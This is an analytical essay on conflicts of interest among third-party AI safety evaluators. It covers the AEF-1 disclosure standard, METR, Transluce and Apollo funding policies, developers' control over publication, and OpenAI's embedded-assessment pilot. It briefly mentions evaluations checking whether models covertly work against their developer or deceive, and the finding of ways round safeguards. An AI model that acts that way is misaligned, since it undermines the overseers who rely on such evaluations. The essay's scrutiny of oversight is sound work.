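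*The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (2025), a later version of the work, concludes that current disclosure practices don't close this gap in credibility. That is unsurprising, since readers who can't tell how much a conflict changed a result will trust careful authors less, along with biased ones.

People may also be more suspicious in a survey than in their work. Lab Manager reported that researchers at Carnegie Mellon found authors' disclosures had no effect on how journal reviewers judged the papers, even though these reviewers were experts whose task was to find weaknesses.

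Patients seem to react much the same way. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and Robertson, 2021) reports a field experiment with 1,903 patients at an American hospital. Before their appointments, some received a letter disclosing their doctor's financial ties to industry. The letters informed patients, but those who got one trusted their doctors about as much as other patients did, and were no more likely to miss or cancel the appointment. This is better evidence than the coin-jar experiment, because the patients had a real stake and the disclosure came from the hospital, so the doctor wasn't watching them read it.

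A disclosure can even increase trust. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that readers of a blog took a sponsorship notice as a sign that the blogger was an expert, which made her more persuasive. The effect shrank when readers thought about the notice carefully. The same could easily happen in AI, where a statement that a leading developer hired an evaluator and gave her access to its systems also sounds like a recommendation.

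*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets on how people use advice. Only signs of the advice's quality independently predicted how much weight people gave it. The paper didn't study disclosure, but its result suggests that an evaluator's credentials may influence readers more than a disclosure of her fee.

Disclosure in a published report has one clear advantage over disclosure on a slip of paper in a laboratory experiment, which is that not every reader has to discount the report correctly. If a thousand readers skip the disclosure but one specialist takes it seriously, reruns the tests and publishes a mistake she finds in the report, the others benefit too. She can do this only if she has access to the evidence, so redactions also weaken disclosure.

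Evaluators also publish repeatedly, which should help readers learn whom to trust, but readers of safety reports rarely find out how accurate a report was. Even in the coin-jar experiment, where everyone heard the jar's true value after each of the last three rounds, estimators didn't improve, though three rounds may be too few.

### Refusal and punishment

Disclosure helps people refuse an adviser only if they can find another. Rodwin notes that patients often lack the time or money to look for a doctor without a conflict, and may learn about the conflict shortly before surgery, when they have already decided to go ahead. Readers of an AI evaluation can't choose another evaluator at all.

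People who can change advisers may do so for bad reasons. Sah and Feiler (2020) found a "disclosure penalty": after a disclosure, people were keener to change advisers even when they could see for themselves that the advice was good. If buyers of AI systems reacted the same way, an evaluator who described her ties in detail could lose out to one who described them vaguely. This is a reason to require all evaluators to disclose the same things.

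Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave conflicted advice less weight when they also had a second opinion from someone with no conflict. This seemed to work only under demanding conditions: people had to receive both opinions at the same time, know which was which, and see that the conflicted one was biased. For an AI model, that would mean publishing a report from an evaluator with no stake alongside the paid one. That evaluator would need similar access to the model, or readers could attribute any disagreement to what she hadn't seen.

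Disclosure can protect the adviser from punishment. According to Rodwin, since a 1990 California court ruling, lawyers have advised doctors and medical centres that disclosing financial ties lowers their legal risk, because they can argue that the patient knew and consented. An AI evaluator who discloses her fee could likewise argue that readers had fair warning. A disclosure rule therefore needs to penalise false or missing disclosures without letting an accurate disclosure excuse a biased report.

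Someone also has to read the declarations and act on them. Bruton and Sacco ran an experiment modelled on US rules for federally funded research, under which institutions review their own researchers' financial interests. Reviewers tended to judge disclosures in line with their own or their institution's interests. A developer that vetted its own evaluators' declarations would have the same problem, and a government institute that relies on the developer's goodwill for access to its next model might too.

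## The disclosure rules that AI evaluators have written for themselves

AI evaluators have begun to write their own code of conduct, as mediators' professional bodies did for mediators. On December 4, 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Evaluators complete the standard's checklist about their own work and publish it with their findings. The Forum names METR, SecureBio and Transluce among the standard's early adopters.

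### Forbidden ties and declared ties

AEF-1 prohibits some ties and only requires evaluators to disclose others. The firmest condition among the provisions that Bak-Coleman quotes in his December 2026 essay is that the developer whose system is being examined must not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. A developer's subsidiary therefore can't qualify as an independent evaluator of its parent, even if it discloses the relationship.

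The evaluator must have "clearly disclosed" any conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. If a competitor of the developer owns shares in the evaluator, the evaluator must declare them. One checklist question is whether anyone on the evaluation team also works for the developer or a direct competitor. This question falls under the duty to disclose, so an evaluator who truthfully answers yes has apparently complied.

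Evaluators must also publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, as Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* explains. This leaves each organisation to set many of the rules itself, including whether to take developers' money. Transluce allows itself to accept fees from the developers it evaluates, which suggests that the Forum's chair doesn't regard a fee as control.

AEF-1 therefore covers the first step of the mediators' rule, disclosing a conflict, much better than the second, getting the parties' agreement to continue. An evaluator who discloses a conflict can publish without waiting for agreement.

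### Three evaluators, three policies

METR promises to mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose in its reports any that remain. As described earlier, it counts something as a conflict if a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Mediators use a similar test to identify conflicts that nobody can waive, but a mediator who has such a conflict must withdraw, while METR may continue with a conflict it can't remove as long as it tells readers.

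Transluce relies more on disclosure. It refuses money that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits, but it may accept payments and donations from developers and their employees. Each year it publishes the share of its revenue that comes from them. In 2025, unrestricted donations from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees made up 32% of revenue, and those from OpenAI employees made up 6%. Nothing came from the companies themselves, and Transluce had done no paid evaluations when it last updated this policy.

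METR would have refused all of that money. An employee who donates can't cancel an evaluation as a company can, so 38% from staff is less worrying than 38% from their employers would be. It is still a large share to receive from people whose companies Transluce examines, and readers could hardly have guessed the figure if Transluce had not disclosed it.

Transluce's policy also requires developers that pay for an evaluation to disclose the payment themselves, including when they use the result to satisfy a regulator. This rule is useful because many people will see an evaluator's finding only as a line in the developer's own safety report, which could easily omit a fee that the evaluator declared in its original publication.

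Apollo Research generally charges developers the market rate and argues that evaluators deserve fair pay. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the company takes no payment that depends on the outcome of an evaluation. It accepts no investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and no grants from them outside its contracts. It also removes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from the evaluation of that developer. Because Apollo evaluates all the major labs, the ban on investments would in practice also keep a developer's rivals from investing in Apollo. But the ban doesn't cover sales, so a developer could still buy Apollo's monitoring product.

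| Evaluator | Does not take | Takes |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Money from AI companies; donations from employees of frontier developers | Free tokens and access |
| Transluce | Money that brings editorial control or puts subjects off limits | Fees and donations from developers and their staff, and computing credits, all disclosed |
| Apollo Research | Pay that depends on findings; investments and miscellaneous grants from organisations it evaluates | Market-rate fees |

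All three policies could satisfy a requirement to have a published policy, even though one evaluator refuses fees that another normally charges. A reader who sees that an evaluator follows AEF-1 still has to look up its policy.

### An evaluator in talks about a job

METR applied these rules in an awkward case when it assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Between mid-August and late October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, and their combined effort came to roughly 2.5 full-time jobs. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment beyond free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

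One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this in its report's description of how it did the work, but Bak-Coleman points out that METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment on the AEF-1 checklist.

That answer was correct, because someone who is discussing a job doesn't yet have it. But a reader who skipped to the checklist, the natural place to look for conflicts, would have seen no conflict reported under employment and could have missed the talks.

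A possible job can matter more to an evaluator than a fee, because the fee goes to her organisation and the salary would go to her. Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 a year and the developer might offer her $800,000. If she would stay four years, the job is worth an extra $2.4 million. If she thinks an unwelcome finding would lower her chance of getting it by ten percentage points, the finding costs her $240,000 on average, more than she now earns in a year. These figures are invented, but they show why staff at a non-profit that refuses every fee can still have a serious conflict of interest. The job might also come with shares, and Anthropic itself thinks evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the companies they examine.

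The assessment left plenty of room for judgment, including about which number to put first. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI and called that judgment substantially uncertain.

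It is also hard to tell whether a job-seeker would lean towards a high or a low estimate, so readers wouldn't know which way to correct for the job talks. A high estimate might please investors in Anthropic's coming share sale, who want a company that improves quickly, but it might alarm regulators for the same reason.

METR's policy puts mitigation first, and METR's obvious options for this conflict were to take the evaluator off the team once the talks began, ask for the talks to wait until after publication, or have a colleague with no such prospects redo the parts that depended most on judgment. Bak-Coleman's entry on the episode covers the disclosure and the checklist but not whether METR took any such step. The talks matter little if the evaluator only tidied data that others then checked, but they affect the whole report if the evaluator wrote the conclusion.

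METR still deserves some credit for disclosing the job talks, since the checklist had no question about them. Under a rule limited to the listed questions, nobody outside would have known about the talks.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

Bak-Coleman had already criticised the Forum in November 2026, arguing that wealthy donors, their foundations and a flow of staff tied its members to the AI industry. He writes that people involved in the project then contacted him and referred him to AEF-1, but their reply didn't persuade him. He calls the standard "Swiss cheese" and notes that it is about 19 pages long, while the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about one. Nearly all of the standard's 39 references concern AI, and about a third are to work from the Forum's own circle, so it draws on little of the long history of research on conflicts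 of interest in other fields.

A short list of references doesn't make a rule defective. AEF-1 has both a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts and a checklist, the kind of list that the drafters of the mediators' standards avoided. The general duty is broad enough to cover a job offer or a sister's shares, so an omission from the checklist doesn't always leave a gap in the standard. Whether Bak-Coleman is right depends partly on whether evaluators follow the general duty or the checklist in practice.

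Bak-Coleman's strongest argument concerns past work. The employment question is in the present tense, so it doesn't cover someone who left the developer last month or has just finished a consulting contract there. The journal PNAS, by contrast, treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before submission. Bak-Coleman found that a contributor to METR's May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI among others, had recently left OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention this. He also found that a co-author of a Transluce evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4o model had earlier consulted for OpenAI and is listed as a contributor to the company's own safety document for that model.

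Neither example shows that anyone slanted a finding. People who have worked at a developer often know best what its problems are, and some of them left because they disagreed with it. But the first example does show that the general duty failed to get a fairly obvious tie onto the checklist. The Forum could easily fix this by asking about the past four years instead of the present day. PNAS's rule would help less with the METR evaluator, whose tie lay in the future, so the question would also need to cover offers and negotiations.

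The objection about rivals also holds, because the control condition applies only to the developer under examination. Evaluators need only disclose a competitor's stake. Bak-Coleman compares this with the rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write guidelines for treating heart disease. Both organizations treat a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one in the guideline. A member with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects.

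His example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI announced it as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't bar Goodfire from the work. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over the company. Small investors usually have none, and a ban on every such stake would shrink an already short list of qualified evaluators. The cardiologists' compromise is attractive for that reason, but it would be hard to copy. A guideline panel can separate discussion from decision because it votes, whereas in a small evaluation team the people who run the analysis largely settle the conclusion as they work.

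To illustrate conflicts involving family and friends, Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister before evaluating it. No specific question on the checklist would reveal this. The gap is easy to close, because people generally know whether they have recently given shares to a relative.

Friendships are harder to record on a disclosure form. METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges, who quotes this passage, praises METR's candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem, because under the independence rules for accountants, someone who had dated or lived with the people under audit would have a conflict of interest. The disclosure is also too vague to act on, because it doesn't specify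 which company the friends work for or whether the METR staff who have them helped assess that company. For each report, METR could state how many of its evaluators have close ties to the developer and whether any of them led the work. That would bring it closer to the precision that federal mediators owe the parties, without publishing anyone's private life.

Bak-Coleman's other two objections concern problems that a form can record but do little to fix. The first is that evaluators want developers to invite them back. AEF-1 can't remove that wish, and because nearly every evaluator would have to declare it, a declaration wouldn't help readers tell evaluators apart. The second is that donors may hold stakes in AI companies, which the standard doesn't require evaluators to disclose. The members' own policies on donors go further than the checklist but still leave gaps. METR's ban on donations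 from developers' employees, for example, doesn't cover developers' investors. To disclose its donors' stakes, an evaluator would first have to ask them what they own.

If the Forum adopted every rule that Bak-Coleman cites, careful readers would have more information, but nobody would gain the power to act on a declared interest. In medicine, a journal editor can reject a paper after its author declares an interest, and the heart associations can take away a panel member's vote. An evaluator who completes AEF-1 reports to readers, who can only discount the report, and experiments suggest they do that badly.

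### Who decides what readers see

Publication rights matter as much as money, because a developer that can suppress a report does not need to influence its author. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers report that they changed minor wording and some points of method but none of their conclusions. They had agreed to the review before Anthropic offered evaluators deeper access, and METR expected better terms in future.

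Disclosure works poorly when a developer can veto publication. Suppose a developer commissions ten reviews and blocks the three worst. The other seven are published, each with a truthful statement that the developer had a veto and changed nothing. A reader who looks up all seven will find no sign of a problem, because the only evidence is in the three unpublished reviews.

For its November assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. This is a clear improvement, because readers can at least judge how much the redactions matter. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason for a company that has called for the industry to slow down, but a company that cared only about staying ahead of its competitors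 would want the same thing.

### The open letter of September 2026

The Forum set out what embedded evaluators should have in its open letter of September 18, 2026. The AI Evaluator Forum addressed it to all frontier AI companies and listed five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control, and both disclose and mitigate their conflicts of interest.
2. Each company should embed several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and let them show where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.
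3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board, and the company should redact only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. Companies shouldn't be able to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
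5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, apart from sensitive data that belongs to customers and other outsiders.

The first condition closes part of the gap that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. It bars all frontier AI companies from owning or governing an embedded evaluator, including rivals of the developer under examination. It would still allow a small stake like the one Anthropic bought in Goodfire. The second condition lets readers compare two reports on the same model without guessing at anybody's motives, which no disclosure can do.

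Although the letter names lawsuits and lost funding, the fourth leaves out the punishment that evaluators may have most reason to fear, which is not being invited back by a developer that disliked their report.

Transluce later said the letter had more than 200 signatories. Besides Hinton and Russell, they include the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Yejin Choi, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency. All of them signed in a personal capacity. The heads of Transluce, FAR.AI and several other evaluation organisations also signed, as did staff of METR and SecureBio. These people know the work best, and their organisations would get much more of it if companies followed the letter's recommendations. That is a mild conflict of interest, though most of the academics and campaigners on the list don't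 share it.

The letter describes its conditions as incomplete and calls for someone to standardise, codify and enforce them. Transluce was one of the organisations behind the letter, and its chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance all signed it. Eight weeks after the letter, Transluce had to negotiate terms of its own for a project with OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, due to start in early December 2026, to examine the tests that OpenAI uses to look for deception and similar behaviour in its models.

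| What the letter calls for | What Transluce obtained |
|---|---|
| No payment that depends on findings | No payment at all; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Direct contact with the board | Yes, with a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also gets the unredacted report |
| Full editorial control | Yes, except that Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
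| Redaction only to protect critical interests | OpenAI may request redaction of intellectual property and "other non-public information" |
| Access like that of highly privileged employees | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on any further requests |

Transluce published all of this before the work began, and it will use AEF-1 to document the conditions in its final report. It will also report what further access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This disclosure is about as good as any in the field. Readers will know in advance that the public report can't cover the internal models.

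OpenAI also has to approve each member of the embedded team, and may screen them for conflicts of interest. It has good reason to check who will have access to its secrets, but the ties that would worry OpenAI, such as a past job with a competitor, are different from those that would worry the public, such as a future job with OpenAI. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, on terms they haven't yet settled, so Transluce will be writing its report on the pilot while it negotiates access for the next assessment.

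## Evaluators who take no fee but depend on the developer in other ways

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI can still decline to give it access again next year. A developer can have power over an evaluator even without paying it. The evaluator still needs permission to see the developer's systems, and often to publish what it finds. Its staff may hope to work for the developer one day, and its donors may own part of the company.

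Access can work like a fee. Suppose an evaluator takes no payment from developers but raises $3 million a year from donors, who support it because it has access to three companies. If one company ends that access and donations fall by a third, the evaluator loses $1 million a year, the same as losing a $1 million fee from that company. Donors might reward an evaluator that lost access because it was honest, but it can't count on this, because a developer can give an innocuous reason for ending access, such as a shortage of staff to supervise visits.

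### Public money and closed doors

Britain's publicly funded AI Security Institute has typically tested new models before their release. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on September 9 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. People in Britain began to fear that only the US government would review frontier AI in future.

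OpenAI and Anthropic both launched new models on September 22. The White House had asked the companies not to share the models with the institute until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

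Neither report suggests that a company was punishing the institute for an unwelcome finding, and in the later case the request came from a government. But the institute depended on other people's permission, however secure its budget was. A legal right to inspect would help more than a larger grant. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, although the developer might sell elsewhere first, and the institute would still have no access to models that the company uses only internally.

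### From Altman's pledge to OpenAI's pilot

Private evaluators have no government backing, so their access depends on what they can negotiate. On September 12, the day Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-like access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, soon described a possible arrangement in which evaluators would have access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documentation. They would work there continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and have a clear way to escalate concerns.

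OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced a narrower arrangement in which four organisations would each examine a particular part of the company's work.

| Assessor | Agreed work | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six staff spend four months checking whether models covertly work against their developer | Normally charges developers market rates |
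| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of one kind of training; a second assessment is agreed in outline | Accepts no fees from AI companies |
| Transluce | Staff spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment | None; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Goodfire | Analyses the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | A commercial firm |

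The four have different relationships with OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it may reasonably expect another approach.

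METR can set its own priorities, but only within the selected training run, which is OpenAI's largest. That run is a sensible place to look for problems, though METR could do excellent work there and still miss problems in a different run.

The evaluators have been frank about these limits. Transluce will see raw records of how several models reason, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access", so the pilot is only a step towards embedded evaluation. Seven weeks earlier, Apollo Research had argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's.

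Apollo's decision to accept less access isn't hypocritical, because an evaluator with partial access can find more than one with none. But it does show that OpenAI had the stronger bargaining position. Apollo needed OpenAI's consent to examine its internal systems, and OpenAI could have invited another evaluator instead.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports harsher outside criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She asked listeners to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

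OpenAI's Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Both points are fair, and a developer has good reason to begin with a limited trial before it opens its systems to dozens of outsiders. But by the evaluators' own descriptions, the pilot doesn't provide the employee-like access that Altman promised. Mowshowitz also says the pilot falls short of the pledge, though he is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody forced it to.

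### What employees may tell an evaluator

Employees know where a company's practices differ from its documented procedures. Von Arx said that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI's pilot restricts these interviews in two ways.

OpenAI keeps a list of employees whom Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. That may work for routine questions, but an employee who wants to report a problem with her manager may stay silent if the company will learn that she asked to talk.

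The other restriction is that Apollo can't use information from a conversation with an employee in what it publishes unless OpenAI formally confirms it, a step called attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week in August. Apollo can look for the gap in the system's records and, if it finds one, report it without OpenAI's confirmation. If the records are outside its scope, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

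A sensible reason for attestation is that the engineer might be wrong or repeating a rumour, and publishing an error would be unfair to OpenAI. But the rule makes OpenAI a gatekeeper for facts about its own conduct. If it declines to confirm something, readers will know that Apollo could not establish a point but may have to guess what it was.

A dispute over dismissed researchers has made these restrictions more sensitive. By October 9, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, who were accused of sharing information with METR. They later said they were worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident, according to NPR. After the November announcement, he wrote that Altman's pledge had been "an awkward overpromise" that the company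 wanted to walk back quietly.

A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and an employee who shares them without permission isn't excused just because the recipient is an evaluator. But a technical contact's job is to give evaluators information, so whether a dismissal is fair depends on what the person shared and what the company had authorised. The researchers' criticism of the pilot doesn't establish whether the dismissal was fair, and Korbak isn't a disinterested critic, because the company fired him. His complaint about access is still easy to check against the published terms, which support it.

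Whoever was right, the case may make other employees more cautious. An engineer who isn't sure what she may tell METR or Apollo now has a strong reason to share less. Evaluators would then lose information even if OpenAI never meant to discourage anyone. A written rule could reduce this harm by listing what staff may tell an evaluator without asking first and protecting those who follow it.

### Bargaining over publication

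A few days after Amodei promised evaluators freedom from editorial control, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two anonymous sources, both familiar with the talks, said the companies feared that embedded staff would carry trade secrets to rivals.

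According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), Stan's summary of the Reuters report, the companies still wanted strict control on October 5 at the earliest. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Anthropic replied that this account didn't fit all its relationships. Evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. With new evaluators, it keeps a right to review and approve reports while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators may say when it has made large cuts.

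Anthropic concedes a lot in its answer. A right to approve a report goes further than a right to correct it. A newcomer may well misunderstand a complicated system, but a factual review would catch many of the evaluator's mistakes. To earn its freedom, a new evaluator must first write reports that Anthropic is willing to approve, at the stage when the evaluator most wants the relationship to last. New evaluators are also the most likely to come from outside the existing circle.

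Reuters described two other measures under discussion. One would have the developer's employees observe embedded teams, which would protect secrets but could make interviews less frank. The other would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If the rule applied to individual staff, an evaluator could comply by running separate teams. If it applied to whole organisations, each evaluator would depend on a single developer for all its embedded work. It would then have far more to lose by displeasing that developer, and nobody could compare two companies from the inside.

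The same information is often both a trade secret and evidence about safety. The amount of computing power used in a training run, for instance, would interest a competitor and may also help an evaluator judge how fast a model's abilities are growing. One person with experience of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. In the pilot, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is good but hard to apply when a fact is both confidential and embarrassing, because OpenAI can truthfully cite confidentiality.

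An earlier report, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, shows how developers' control has worked in practice. METR first wrote a private report for each participating company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version. Even without approving METR's conclusions, the companies could affect how well readers could check them. Suppose METR learned six reassuring facts and four worrying ones, and a company approved all the reassuring facts but only one of the worrying ones. METR could still base its conclusion on all ten, but readers would see six reassuring facts and only one worrying one, and might think METR too gloomy.

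METR and the research group Redwood Research faced a different kind of influence when they investigated the Hugging Face incident. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) recounts that they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had access to more than a thousand records of the agents' activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. After OpenAI commented on a draft, the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They said the report omitted nothing relevant to their conclusions apart from the exclusions they identified, and they praised the access OpenAI had given them.

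Comments from the examined party often improve a report, and journalists and academics routinely revise for tone. But most people read only the first page, so moving an alarming fact from the summary to page thirty makes a report much less alarming, even though it is just as accurate. Evaluators could let readers judge the effect of such revisions by publishing a list of the changes a developer requested and which of them the evaluators made, with confidential details removed.

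In its September principles for outside assessors, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). If an evaluator discovers a way round a model's safeguards, it would be reckless to publish the method before the developer can close the gap. The case for waiting is weaker when the finding is that the company broke its own rules, because nobody can exploit that news and a delay lets the company announce a remedy alongside it. A fixed deadline would at least prevent the company from delaying publication indefinitely.

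The ban on publishing results about internal models may be the pilot's most important restriction, since GovAI argues that the risks of frontier AI depend on how developers use and govern models internally. If Transluce finds the same fault in a public model and an internal one, readers will hear only about the fault in the public model. If the fault exists only in the internal model, Transluce can tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public.

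The committee gives evaluators some protection. Transluce takes a disagreement over access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the committee, and can approach the committee directly if that isn't enough. Transluce calls the committee independent, and its members can press executives about a finding that the public never sees. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, so appealing to it works better for correcting the company than for informing outsiders.

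Apollo, like Transluce, won the right to report the limits of its work, including how redactions affected its conclusions. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential to the pilot. The right deters petty refusals, because OpenAI knows they may be published. It is of limited help to readers, because a warning that something important is missing doesn't tell them whether the missing evidence was good or bad.

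### Staff who move between developers and evaluators

Most people who understand frontier models learned about them by working with them, and few places offer that work. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. An Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation.

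METR's spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. That answers the charge that a director's spouse was investigating the director's own organisation. If the same investigator worked on a later evaluation of OpenAI, the conflict of interest would be obvious, even if both people were honest.

Bak-Coleman describes a wider pattern of people moving between companies, charities and evaluators. The chief executive of Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later ran a charity's AI programme. A METR board member was once a founding adviser at Transluce. Two evaluators with a link like this may be less separate than they appear, which matters when people treat agreement between them as confirmation.

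AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees of developers are well suited to judging what models can do. A former employee may know which monitoring records to request and which reassuring answers to distrust. Evaluators that hired only people who had never worked for a developer might be independent but easy to fool.

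The reply justifies hiring such people, but not giving them every assignment. Suppose 200 people can do this work, and 120 of them used to work for one of four developers, 30 at each. Banning all 120 would leave 80 evaluators. Barring people only from evaluating their former employer would leave 170 for each developer. This narrower rule keeps most of the expertise and removes the most obvious tie, although evaluators can also have friends at other developers or own shares in them.

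The conflict of interest from a possible future job with a developer is harder to manage than one from a past job. An evaluator who has left OpenAI and sold her shares has nothing more to gain from it, but one who hopes to join has a reason to be agreeable, as the METR evaluator's talks with Anthropic illustrated. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". Such a period could bar evaluators from joining a competitor soon after an assessment, which a developer has an obvious reason to insist on because it protects its secrets. It could also bar them from joining the developer itself, which is the protection that readers of the report need.

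A two-year ban on joining the developer would also keep some of the best people out of evaluation if evaluators earn less than developers' staff. Evaluation organizations could offset this by paying departing staff during the waiting period, but they would need more money from donors or a public fund.

### Donors with shares in the developers

Bak-Coleman mainly objects to how evaluators are funded. He argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, which set up organisations that call themselves independent evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. Some of its largest donors regard advanced AI as a threat to humanity.

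Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded a watchdog called "Cleaner Futures". Most people would rightly be suspicious. He thinks these funding ties would fail METR's own reasonable-outsider test for conflicts of interest.

The size of a donor's stake in a developer matters. Suppose a donor holds $1 billion of the developer's shares and gives an evaluator $5 million a year. A report that lowers the developer's value by 1% costs the donor $10 million, twice the annual grant. The donor may never mention this and may sincerely want the truth, but the evaluator's director still knows who pays the salaries, even if the money comes through a charity.

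Bak-Coleman expects people to answer that some of these billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. This reduces the concern about greed, because the donors no longer grow richer when the shares rise, but it can leave evaluators financially tied to the developer. A charity that holds the shares has more to give away when the developer prospers, and some of that money may go to evaluators, whose budgets would then rise and fall with the developer's share price.

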